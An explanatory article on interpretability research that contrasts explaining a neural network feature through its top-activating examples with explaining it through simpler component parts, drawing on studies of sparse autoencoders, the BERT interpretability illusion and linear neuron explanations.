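# Explaining Neural Network Features by Activating Examples and by Composition from Simpler Parts

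## Three questions about a learned feature

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple calculations, using numbers set during training. These calculations produce internal quantities that rise for some inputs and stay near zero for others. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, call such a quantity a feature. They have two main ways of explaining one. Some collect the inputs that give the feature its highest values and look for what those inputs share. Others break the feature down into simpler parts and describe those. Both methods tend to produce a short English phrase, sometimes the same one, so it is easy to assume that they provide the same knowledge.

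Suppose a researcher runs a hundred thousand pictures through an image network, sorts them by the value of one feature, and finds a blue square in each of the top fifty. She now knows that, in this collection, the feature's highest values go with blue squares. Because she looked only at the top of the list, she does not know whether a blue triangle gives half the value or none. She also does not know whether the network detects blue and square separately and then combines them, or responds to the whole pattern in one step. Finally, she does not know how the network uses the feature afterwards, or whether it uses it at all.

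### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights adjusted during training, and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule to the results. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one position in the resulting list, and its activation on a given input is the number in that position. If a layer has two neurons with activations of 3 and 4 for some picture, its activation vector is (3, 4).

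A direction is a fixed set of weights for computing a single number from an activation vector. For that picture, the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the direction (1, 0) gives 3, the activation of the first neuron. The neurons are therefore only a few of the possible directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example from word embeddings, the vectors by which language models represent words. "Gender" and "royalty" appear to be directions in these embeddings, so the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives the vector for "queen".

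The same paper acknowledges that "feature" is hard to define, and considers three working definitions without committing to any. To ask how a feature can be explained, it is enough to define it as a neuron, or a direction in a layer's activations, that someone treats as one unit.

Neurons are often poor units for explaining a network because many are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as directions that overlap a little. Elhage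 and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network began to store the others as well, in overlapping directions, which worked because two features were seldom active at once. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, the readings for its neighbours also change slightly.

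A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only in A, the model gets A right and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore pushes the neuron towards having two unrelated meanings.

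A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. For an activation vector x,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this input, and most of the strengths are zero. Each feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector determines the strength: the SAE forms a weighted sum of the activations with it, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. Its decoder vector, dᵢ, is what the feature then contributes to the sum. Training penalises both a poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. A picture of a blue square might come out as 0.9 of a "blue" vector plus 1.2 of a "square" vector, or as one "blue square" vector, and Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units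 of Analysis*, argue that the penalty pushes larger dictionaries towards the single vector.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation samples and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They point out that the procedure does not use the features' effects later in the network. Those effects can therefore serve as an independent check, but nothing in the training ties a feature to them.

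An SAE takes an activation vector and rebuilds the same vector through a few active features. A transcoder also uses a few active features, but it takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and must produce the vector that leaves it. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are blocks of neurons in a language model that transform the activation vector at each word. If "blue" and "square" go in and "blue square" comes out, the transcoder must contain some route from the inputs to the output, and researchers can follow such routes back to earlier features.

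### When it fires, what feeds it, what it changes

The researcher with her fifty blue squares has three separate questions to answer. Which inputs make the feature fire, meaning take a high value? What does the network compute the feature from? What does the feature change later in the network, including in the output?

Earlier interpretability papers have made these distinctions. Bricken and colleagues want people to be able to interpret when each feature is active and, separately, how changing its value affects later layers. They also want the two interpretations to be consistent, which there would be little reason to require if one guaranteed the other. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish what causes a component to activate from what happens after it does, and they class explanations drawn from top-activating examples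 as only correlational.

This gap affects a common method of explaining features, in which a language model describes a feature and the description is scored by how well it predicts the feature's activation on new text. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept that a good score distinguishes text that activates the feature from text that does not, but argue that it does not confirm the feature's causal role. They also cite work in which a linear probe (a direction fitted to detect some property) was accurate, yet pushing the activations along that direction did not reliably change behaviour. They compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetic, where looking and weighing fail but a magnet works. By the same reasoning, collecting more examples that activate a feature, such as another fifty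 blue squares, would not establish its causal role.

We can also know what a feature changes without knowing what the network computes it from. Forcing the blue-square feature on and watching the output tests only the part of the network that comes after the feature.

### What if things had been different?

Deciding which descriptions amount to understanding requires a standard of explanation that does not favour either camp from the start. The philosopher James Woodward offers a usable one in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997). He holds that an explanation succeeds if and only if it answers a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

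His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The textbook derivation adds up the contributions of many small segments to get E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. A physicist can use this formula to work out fields she has not measured. The field doubles if the charge doubles, and halves if the distance doubles. The same method gives the field if the wire is bent into a circle or replaced with a sphere. It also shows which changes make no difference, such as using iron instead of copper.

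Prediction alone does not meet the standard. A barometer reading predicts a storm because a fall in air pressure causes both, but changing the reading will not start or stop a storm. Woodward therefore considers only what would happen under interventions, which are changes to the suspected cause that reach the effect only through that cause and do not coincide with another cause of the effect. He also requires the relationship to be invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with a spring, whose pull is proportional to its stretch until it is stretched too far. Such a relationship is still explanatory within the range where it holds.

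If the researcher has only sorted photographs, she is in much the same position as the barometer reader. Perhaps every blue square in her collection was a parking sign, and the feature responds to the white letter P. She can check by repainting one sign red, or erasing the letter, and running the picture again. This intervention on the input shows her what the feature depends on in the picture, but not the steps between the picture and the feature.

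According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that this criterion will always count the most detailed description as the best explanation, because people can use it to answer the most what-if questions. The objection is strong for neural networks. A person with the complete list of weights can answer every such question by running the modified network, but nobody thinks that having a copy of a network amounts to understanding it. A sensible repair is to count only the questions that a person can answer from the explanation alone, before running the network. She can then run it to check her answers.

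Five what-if questions cover most of what people want from an explanation of a feature. For the blue-square feature they are:

1. A similar new input: will the feature fire on a fresh photograph of a blue square from the same source as the old ones?
2. An input from a different source: will it fire on a child's drawing of a blue square, or on a satellite picture of a swimming pool?
3. Removal of a suspected part: if the researcher sets an earlier "blue" feature to zero, does the blue-square feature go quiet?
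4. The effect on the output: when the feature fires in the ordinary course of things, which outputs become more likely because of it?
5. The result of an edit: if she forces the feature to a high value on a picture of a red circle, or switches it off along with several others, what will the network do?

A reliable correlation is enough to predict whether a feature will activate on a new input similar to the examples. It may not be enough for inputs from a different source, because a pattern that held among parking signs can fail among drawings. Sharkey and colleagues note that annotators have interpreted activating examples from different datasets differently. Predicting the effect of removing a suspected part requires a hypothesis about the network's earlier steps, which a list of pictures does not contain.

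Asking how a feature affects the output is nearly the same as asking what an edit to it will do if the edit is a single small change, but the answers differ when the change is large. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, a fragile tool whose effects depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the architecture. Several edits at once are also hard to predict from their separate effects. An SAE's decoder adds its features up, but *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make their effects reinforce or suppress one another, so the joint effect can't be predicted just by adding up the separate ones.

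Under superposition, even a single edit can affect more than one feature. If the directions of two features are 80 degrees apart, pushing the activations 10 units along one also moves the reading along the other by 10 × cos 80°, or about 1.7. If the output then changes, either feature could be responsible, and the edit was not an intervention, in Woodward's sense, on the feature the researcher meant to change.

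Researchers can also rerun a network on the same picture with one number changed. Even so, a successful edit supports a fairly narrow claim. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If changing its activations at some layer changes how often it refuses, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not follow that this is the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

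### Three meanings of "compositional"

Describing what a feature is made of could help where examples fall short, especially in working out what happens when a part is removed. How much it helps depends on what "made of" means, and researchers use "compositional" in at least three senses. In the formula sense, they describe where a neuron fires with a logical combination of named concepts, such as "blue AND square AND NOT sign". In the directions sense, they write a feature's vector as a sum of a few simpler vectors, as when Leask and colleagues split an SAE feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In the circuit sense, they show how earlier features produce the feature's activation through the network's weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, picture this as a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges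 run from earlier features to the later ones they help compute.

Only the circuit sense directly concerns what the network computes the feature from. Formulas describe when a neuron fires, and "blue AND square" can match a neuron's firing perfectly even if the network has no separate unit for blue. Formulas build on Network Dissection, a 2017 method that *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves* (2026) summarizes as measuring how well hidden units align with visual concepts.

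Writing a vector as a sum of directions identifies its parts, which are not the same as its causes. For example, the "Einstein" vector can contain a "Germany" component even if no earlier "Germany" feature helped activate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar distinction in the philosophy of mechanisms, where molecules constitute a cell but most accounts treat that relation as non-causal.

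A circuit does give a causal explanation, but other circuits may pass the same tests. In the experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), several different circuits replicated the same network behaviour.

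## Explaining a feature by the inputs that activate it

Interpretability researchers have largely automated the procedure that produced the fifty blue squares. Their versions differ in which inputs they take from the sorted list and in whether a person or a language model describes the shared pattern.

### From a sorted list to a description

Sorting inputs by activation requires one number per input, but a feature usually produces many. In an image network, a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same weights at every position) produces a grid of activations. In a language model, a feature has a value at every token (a word or word fragment). Researchers usually keep either the largest value or the average, and the choice affects the order. For a feature that responds to blue squares, a photograph with one sharp blue square may rank above a photograph of a wall of pale blue tiles by largest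 value but below it by average.

Until a few years ago, a person usually wrote the description. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) credits Bills and colleagues at OpenAI with automating this step for language models. In 2023 they prompted GPT-4 to explain each neuron of an older model, GPT-2 XL, from the text that most strongly activated that neuron. In the survey's example, a model receives snippets such as "My strongest childhood memories are" and returns "Personal experiences or opinions". Feldhus and Kopf warn that these descriptions are often too broad and depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and on which model writes them.

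A recent pipeline shows how much more than the top of the list researchers now use. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted a detector of AI-written text whose decisions a reviewer could inspect. They applied SAEs to four layers of a small Google language model, gemma-2-2b, which gave them 16,384 features per layer, and then needed a short description of each feature. They proceeded as follows:

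1. For every document in the training corpus, they recorded the feature's largest activation.
2. They set aside the documents in which the feature was inactive and divided the others into quantile bins, which are groups of equal size ordered by activation. With four bins, for example, the top bin would hold the quarter of active documents with the highest values.
3. They drew ten documents spread across the bins, including the inactive one.
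4. They cut each document down to about twenty tokens on either side of the strongest one, and put angle brackets around every token that exceeded 10% of the feature's highest activation anywhere.
5. They gave the snippets, grouped by bin, to another language model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, and asked for a description of at most twenty words.

The descriptions can be very specific. One feature in a corpus of academic peer reviews was described as "double colons following bolded markdown section headers". It was active in more than 54,000 reviews written by GPT-4o and in 11 written by people. Dugan and colleagues then scored each description by how well a model could use it to guess the bins of other documents, and kept only the features whose descriptions scored well.

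The bins show the describing model inputs that activate the feature less strongly, which the blue-square researcher did not have. If blue triangles produce half the activation of blue squares, they will appear in a middle bin, and a careful description can mention them. The inactive documents show some inputs that don't activate the feature. The lowest bins may still add little because of the 10% rule for brackets. If the feature peaks at 5% of its maximum in a document, no word there will be marked, so the describing model can only guess which word activated it.

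### Inputs made to order

Sorting a collection of inputs by how strongly they activate a feature can find only inputs already in the collection. For image networks, researchers can instead create a new input. They start from random pixels, calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the feature's activation, adjust all the pixels accordingly, and repeat until the activation stops rising. This method is harder to apply to text because words can't be changed by small amounts.

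A synthesised image can separate things that always occur together in the photographs. If the blue-square feature actually responds to the white P on parking signs, adding blue would not increase its activation, so the finished image may be full of white Ps on some other background. Sorting the photographs would not have revealed this. However, the procedure can produce images unlike anything the network will ever process, and a single image shows at most one of the patterns that activate a polysemantic neuron.

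Experiments with people have not favoured synthesised images. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reviews two of them. In 2021, Borowski and colleagues showed people images that strongly activated a neuron and asked which of two new images would also activate it. They concluded that real images helped people more than synthesised ones. Zimmermann and colleagues then tested a more causal kind of understanding by asking how covering part of a picture would change a unit's activation. Synthesised images improved people's answers, but had little advantage over real photographs. This is somewhat surprising, since the main argument for synthesising images was that it could separate causes from things that merely accompany them.

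### What people can learn from examples

Colin and colleagues adapted Borowski's task to find out whether people understand dictionary features better than neurons. They chose visual coherence as a measurable definition of interpretability. By this definition, a set of units is more interpretable if people can more reliably recognise a common pattern in the images that most activate a unit, and recognise it again in new images.

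In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activated a unit, and nine contrasting images on the left. Two more images appeared in the middle, and the participant had to choose the one that belonged with the group on the right. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers used 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers from the mid-2010s, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people online, of whom 392 passed the attention checks and met the other requirements. Each person saw only neurons or only dictionary elements.

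The dictionary was not an SAE. It came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of activations A, with one row per image, as

A ≈ ZDᵀ

where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions and Z holds the strength of each direction in each image. No entry in Z or D may be negative, so the parts can only add up and never cancel out. Colin and colleagues preferred this to an SAE because activations after a ReLU are never negative either, whereas an SAE can learn directions that no real activation could follow. For each neuron they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. Each neuron thus had a dictionary element as its counterpart.

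| Experiment | Network | Contrasting images | Correct, neurons | Correct, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | Least activating | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | Weakly activating, similar subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | Weakly activating, similar subject | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The researchers changed the contrasting images in the second and third experiments to address a flaw in the original task. If the strongly activating images all show fish and the contrasting ones all show monkeys, a participant can pick the image without a monkey and never notice that the unit responds to scales. So they looked for contrasting images with the same category labels as the activating ones, or closely related labels. They checked some of the trials by eye and judged that this had only partly worked.

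The 50% guessing rate makes the dictionary's advantage look smaller in the table than it is. If participants answer correctly whenever they see the pattern and guess at random otherwise, then 76.2% correct means they saw the pattern in about 52% of trials, and 85.1% means they saw it in about 70%. The advantage was greater in deeper layers, which are nearer the output. Bricken and colleagues had found a similar advantage for dictionary features in a language model, but their evidence was much weaker because a single author had rated 162 neurons and features.

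ResNet50 and VGG16 appeared about equally easy to understand when judged by their neurons, but ResNet50 appeared easier when judged by dictionary elements. Its dictionary directions were also spread over more neurons, with an average alignment score of 0.40 against VGG16's 0.45, where 1 would mean that each direction coincided with a single neuron. Colin and colleagues first took this as evidence of greater superposition in ResNet50. In the abstract of the journal version (2026), they say only that its representations are "potentially more superposed". The weaker wording is right, because a network could spread each feature over many neurons even if it had fewer features than neurons.

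These experiments give good evidence on the first of the five what-if questions, which concerns similar new inputs. People who have seen nine activating images can usually recognise another from the same collection. But they did not have to describe the pattern or predict what would happen with images from elsewhere. Colin and colleagues found separately that the network's decisions were at least as sensitive to the dictionary elements as to the neurons, but participants could not have learned this from the images. Each dictionary was also built around a single neuron's top images, and the researchers leave open whether a dictionary trained on a whole layer, as SAEs normally are, would do as well.

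### One neuron, several clear patterns

What a feature's top examples share may not be what the feature detects, because the shared pattern can change with the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about this. BERT is a language model that Google introduced in 2018, tiny by today's standards. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer asked about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and reported an event, such as a German bomber being rammed over London in 1940. In a sample of sentences from online novels, the top ones described characters taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher using only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron and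 had no reason to doubt it.

To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues chose neurons at random and collected the ten sentences that activated each one most strongly in one of four collections (the fourth was a random sample of Wikipedia). They made similar sets for random directions in the same layer, as well as sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators examined each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons and in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences, so the patterns were not purely imaginary. But the patterns varied between collections, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four.

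The random directions did just as well as the neurons, with a pattern in 27 of 33 sets. This is perhaps the most damaging result, because there is no reason to think that BERT uses a direction picked at random. If the top examples of such a direction are easy to label, an easy label is weak evidence that the network uses a feature. However, these "neurons" are positions in the layer's output vector, where no ReLU acts on them, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than other directions. A good dictionary feature may well differ from a random direction, but its top examples alone would not prove it.

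Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes for one neuron having several clear patterns, and a small example shows how the main two work together. Suppose BERT described each sentence with only two numbers, and the first was the activation of neuron 221. Questions about songs lie near (5, 4), and sentences about wars lie near (5, −4), so the neuron's activation is about 5 for both. In a collection with many questions about songs and no sentences about wars, the ten sentences with the highest activation will all be about songs. In a collection with the opposite mix, they will all be about wars. The sentences in each top ten resemble one another because they also have similar second numbers, which do not affect the neuron's activation.

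The real collections did differ in this way. A simple linear classifier could identify which of the four a sentence came from using BERT's activation vectors. To test whether the patterns came from clusters of similar sentences, the researchers asked whether the top ten were as close to one another as they were to their nearest neighbours. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the overlap between the two sets of similarities averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are so small that the conclusion that the patterns arise "primarily" from such clusters seems too strong.

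The remaining cause is that some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 in 25. A language model told to describe what ten snippets have in common is also unlikely to answer "nothing".

The study did find some directions with a consistent meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this happened for between 23% and 30% of the combinations of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for 1.9% of the combinations, which would almost never occur by chance. The researchers found these relationships by looking at the whole range of activations, and they argue that the top ten sentences would have been a poor way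 to discover them. A sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top sentences may share something other than the concept the neuron tracks.

The obvious remedy is to use more varied data, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. According to Feldhus and Kopf, researchers now commonly draw examples from large general collections such as The Pile, C4 and FineWeb, and many describe SAE features instead of neurons. But some researchers still use specialised collections. Dugan and colleagues describe one feature as the word "see" when it directs the reader elsewhere "in academic reviews". Every document in their corpus was a review, so the examples can't show whether the feature would also fire on "see page 12" in a cookbook.

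They themselves point out a related problem that more data of the same kind would not solve. Suppose a feature fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, the description will probably just be "the word Tom", and it will get a perfect score when tested on more text from that corpus. In an informal check, they asked language models to turn some of the descriptions into search patterns, then compared the matches with the features' real activations. About half the descriptions were almost perfect. The others were too broad to varying degrees, matching text that activated the feature but also text that didn't.

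Randomly chosen inactive documents will rarely expose such an error, because they differ from the active ones in too many ways. The describing model needs a near miss, such as "Goodbye Tom". Dugan and colleagues suggest finding more of these or writing them artificially. Writing one is an intervention on the input, like repainting the parking sign, but someone must first suspect that "Hello" matters. Colin's contrasting images with the same subject are a milder version of this idea. They rule out the broad category but not every detail that goes with it.

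### When the strongest input is an odd one

Even with perfect data, the input that activates a feature most strongly may not be representative of the inputs that usually activate it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) retells Huszár's thought experiment about a neuron that responds to white noise, the static on an untuned television. A search for the input that activates this neuron most strongly may produce a plain grey square.

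The reason lies in the mathematics of large numbers of pixels. In this kind of noise, each pixel varies around mid-grey, and mid-grey is its single most likely value. An image with every pixel at its most likely value is a grey square. Suppose the neuron's activation follows the probability of the image under the noise, so that it falls as

x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²

rises, where each x is the distance of one pixel from mid-grey. The grey square has a sum of zero and gets the highest activation possible. But if the image has 10,000 pixels and each x has a variance of 1, the sum for real static will be close to 10,000, and will rarely be more than a few hundred away from that. The search has found the true maximum of the function, and yet no sample of static will ever look anything like it.

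This argument shows that a neuron could behave this way, not that any real neuron does. It also applies mainly to synthesised inputs, since a top-ranked photograph is at least real. But real examples can be odd too, and there is some evidence of this in the BERT study. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. A single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was among the top examples for 56 neurons. This is probably because an extreme vector tends to have extreme values in many positions at once, rather than because all 56 neurons specialise in that question. Outliers did not explain the whole illusion, however, because it persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of questions.

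Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where an example lies in the whole distribution of activations, and the quantile bins in the 2026 pipeline do roughly that. A reader who sees snippets from every level can tell whether the top one is typical. Sampling the whole range gives a more accurate picture of the feature, but often one that is harder to interpret. Experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023 suggest that people often understand a neuron's very highest activations but quickly find it harder when they have to account for more of the range.

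### How much of the effect comes from the top

The top examples would still be worth studying if the feature had most of its effect on the network's output there, but a clear pattern in them is not enough reason to assume this. Leavitt and Morcos warn against a similar assumption, that a neuron with a clear pattern is responsible for a definite part of what the network does. One of their examples is a "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues found in a language model in 2017, whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest switched it off two years later, the network could detect and label sentiment almost as well as before, evidently because other neurons carried enough of the same information.

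Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how a neuron's effect is spread over its activation range. They set one channel of ResNet-50 to zero at a time and ran the network on the 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss changed and averaged the two. They then calculated what share of the total change, whether for better or worse, came from the images that activated the channel most.

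| Images included, from the top | Share of the effect, all layers | Share of the effect, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

An image near the top matters more than an average one. The top 100 images make up 0.2% of the collection and account for 1.5% of the effect, between seven and eight times their share. But nearly all of the effect comes from the other images. This matters because well-known methods for describing neurons in image networks used very few images: MILAN used 15, and CLIP-Dissect used 100.

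Setting a channel to zero may exaggerate how evenly the effect is spread across images. If a channel's activation is usually about 0.4, later layers are adapted to values near that, so zero is abnormal even on images where the channel carried no particular information. Replacing the activation with its average would disturb later layers less and might shift more of the effect towards the images that activate the channel most, but 15 images would probably still not be enough.

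Oikarinen and Weng propose to describe the whole range with a weighted sum of concepts, which they call a linear explanation. For an image x, the predicted activation is

s(x) = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

where P(c|x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image, and the weights w say how much each concept adds. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model trained to judge whether a phrase matches a picture. A fitting procedure first gives weights to many concepts at once, with a penalty for using too many. A second procedure then builds a short list. At each step it tries the ten most heavily weighted concepts that remain, adds the one that improves the prediction most, and stops when the gain becomes too small or the list reaches ten.

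The explanation of neuron 136 in the last group of layers begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. If a picture has a 90% chance of containing skis and a 10% chance of containing a snowmobile, those two terms predict an activation of 2.60 × 0.9 + 2.78 × 0.1, or about 2.6. Earlier methods, which look only at the images that activate the neuron most strongly, also found the snow, but they missed the dogs and similar animals that appear in most of the images at lower activations. Sled dogs might be the connection, but the weighted sum cannot confirm this because it describes only when the neuron fires.

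The new explanations predicted activations on unseen images better than the old ones. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and real activations averaged 0.38 when SigLIP supplied the concepts, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A model related to SigLIP made the predictions, which could have favoured the new method, but the new method still did better when Oikarinen and Weng used a model from a different family to make them.

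The results were much less encouraging on a harder test, which replaced each neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's behaviour. On a scale where perfect predictions would score 1 and using the neuron's average activation would score 0, the new method scored 0.07 and the best earlier one 0.02. A reasonably accurate account of when a neuron fires could therefore still be insufficient to reproduce most of what the neuron contributes.

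These results come from neurons in an older image network rather than from dictionary features. Still, more researchers now think that one label is often too few. Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco had already fitted a separate logical formula to each of several activation ranges in 2023. Feldhus and Kopf describe PRISM, a newer method for language models that can give a feature several descriptions. They also call for more work on features that represent different concepts at different activation strengths.

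Several descriptions suit a polysemantic neuron better than one vague phrase covering both cat faces and car fronts. But each extra description makes it easier to fit a neuron by accident. With thousands of concepts to choose from, a list of ten will match almost any set of activations better than a single concept does, even if the neuron doesn't have ten meanings. For this reason, Oikarinen and Weng chose their concepts and weights using 80% of the images and tested the result on the remaining 20%. This guards against accidental fits within ImageNet, but a different set of images, such as satellite photographs, could still produce a different list for the same neuron.

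## Why the same activations can come from different computations

Better data and a fuller sample of the activation range would give the researcher a more accurate account of when her blue-square feature fires. They would not tell her how the network arrives at the activation, even if she made no mistakes with her examples. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Activating examples fix a feature's values on the inputs that someone has run, and on no others.
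2. Different functions can agree on all of those inputs. (A feature's function is the complete rule that gives its activation for every possible input, including the ones nobody has tried.)
3. Networks can compute one function from different parts.
4. The answers to some what-if questions depend on the function or on the parts.

A researcher therefore cannot answer those questions from examples alone, but may be able to infer a good deal more with some knowledge of how networks usually work.

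### Three units for one blue square

Suppose every picture contains a single shape. An earlier layer of the network has a feature b, which is 1 if the shape is blue and 0 otherwise, and a feature s, which is 1 if the shape is a square and 0 otherwise. A later layer has three units. Unit A computes ReLU(b + s − 1). Unit B copies an earlier unit, p, which detects blue squares directly from the pixels without using b or s. Unit C computes ReLU(b), which doesn't depend on whether the shape is a square.

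| Picture | b | s | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If everything blue in the researcher's collection is square, the three units have the same activations on every picture she has. She will get the same top fifty pictures and write the same description whichever unit she studies. A single blue circle would show her that C is different. This is the same kind of failure as in the BERT study, and a better collection can fix it.

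A and B have the same activation in every row of the table, so she has to change the network to tell them apart. If she deletes b by setting it to zero while the network processes a blue square, A becomes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, but B is still 1 because p does not depend on b. Deleting p would set B to zero and leave A unchanged. Deleting b also sets C to zero, so she needs both the blue circle and the deletion to identify A.

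The table also doesn't show what A does for other values of b and s. A ReLU has no upper limit, so a very vivid blue might give b = 2. For a vivid blue circle, with s = 0, A then gives ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1, the same as for an ordinary blue square. A unit that multiplied b by s would match A in all four rows but give 0 for the vivid blue circle. Pictures in which b and s are 0 or 1 therefore can't distinguish the two units, and "blue AND square" describes both correctly only for those pictures.

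p presumably stays at 0 for a vivid blue circle, which would make A and B different functions. But their computations could differ even if the functions were the same. If p had its own copies of the blue and square detectors and did the same arithmetic with them, it would match A on every possible picture, including those A gets wrong, and deleting b would still silence only A.

### Coloured shapes in three codes

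Units A and B rely on different ways of storing coloured shapes in the layer before them. The informal note *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several such codes, using examples that Thorpe devised in 1989 to discuss codes in neuroscience. In a simple case, four colours and four shapes make sixteen coloured shapes, and each neuron is either on or off.

A local code has one neuron for each coloured shape, sixteen in all, and unit B could copy the "blue square" neuron. A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, and a blue square turns on two of them. Unit A needs this code. A dense code uses four neurons and gives each coloured shape its own pattern of on and off, just as four binary digits can represent sixteen numbers.

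A later unit can also detect blue squares in the dense code. If the pattern for a blue square is on, off, on, off, the unit can compute ReLU(n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄ − 1), which is 1 for that pattern and 0 for the other fifteen. Its activations match those of A and B in the table, but the layer before it has no "blue" or "blue square" neuron to delete. Setting n₁ to zero would keep the unit at 0, but it would also change the patterns for seven other coloured shapes.

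Olah argues that the compositional and dense codes differ in strategy, not just in how many neurons represent each item. The two strategies, composition and superposition, compete for the same space. Four on-off neurons have sixteen possible states, which can represent four features that occur in any combination, or sixteen items that occur one at a time, but not sixteen features that combine freely. Networks can mix the strategies if few features are active at once. In another of Thorpe's codes, two neurons firing together mean "green" and another two mean "square", so colours and shapes still combine although no single neuron stands for either.

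The choice of code also affects what the network can compute next. With a local code, one later neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles, because each pair has its own weight. With a compositional code, a single neuron cannot do this. The weights for "black" and "circle" would have to total more than the neuron's threshold, and so would those for "white" and "triangle", so all four would total more than twice the threshold. But the weights for "black" and "triangle" must total no more than the threshold, and so must those for "white" and "circle", which contradicts this by limiting the same four weights to at most twice the threshold.

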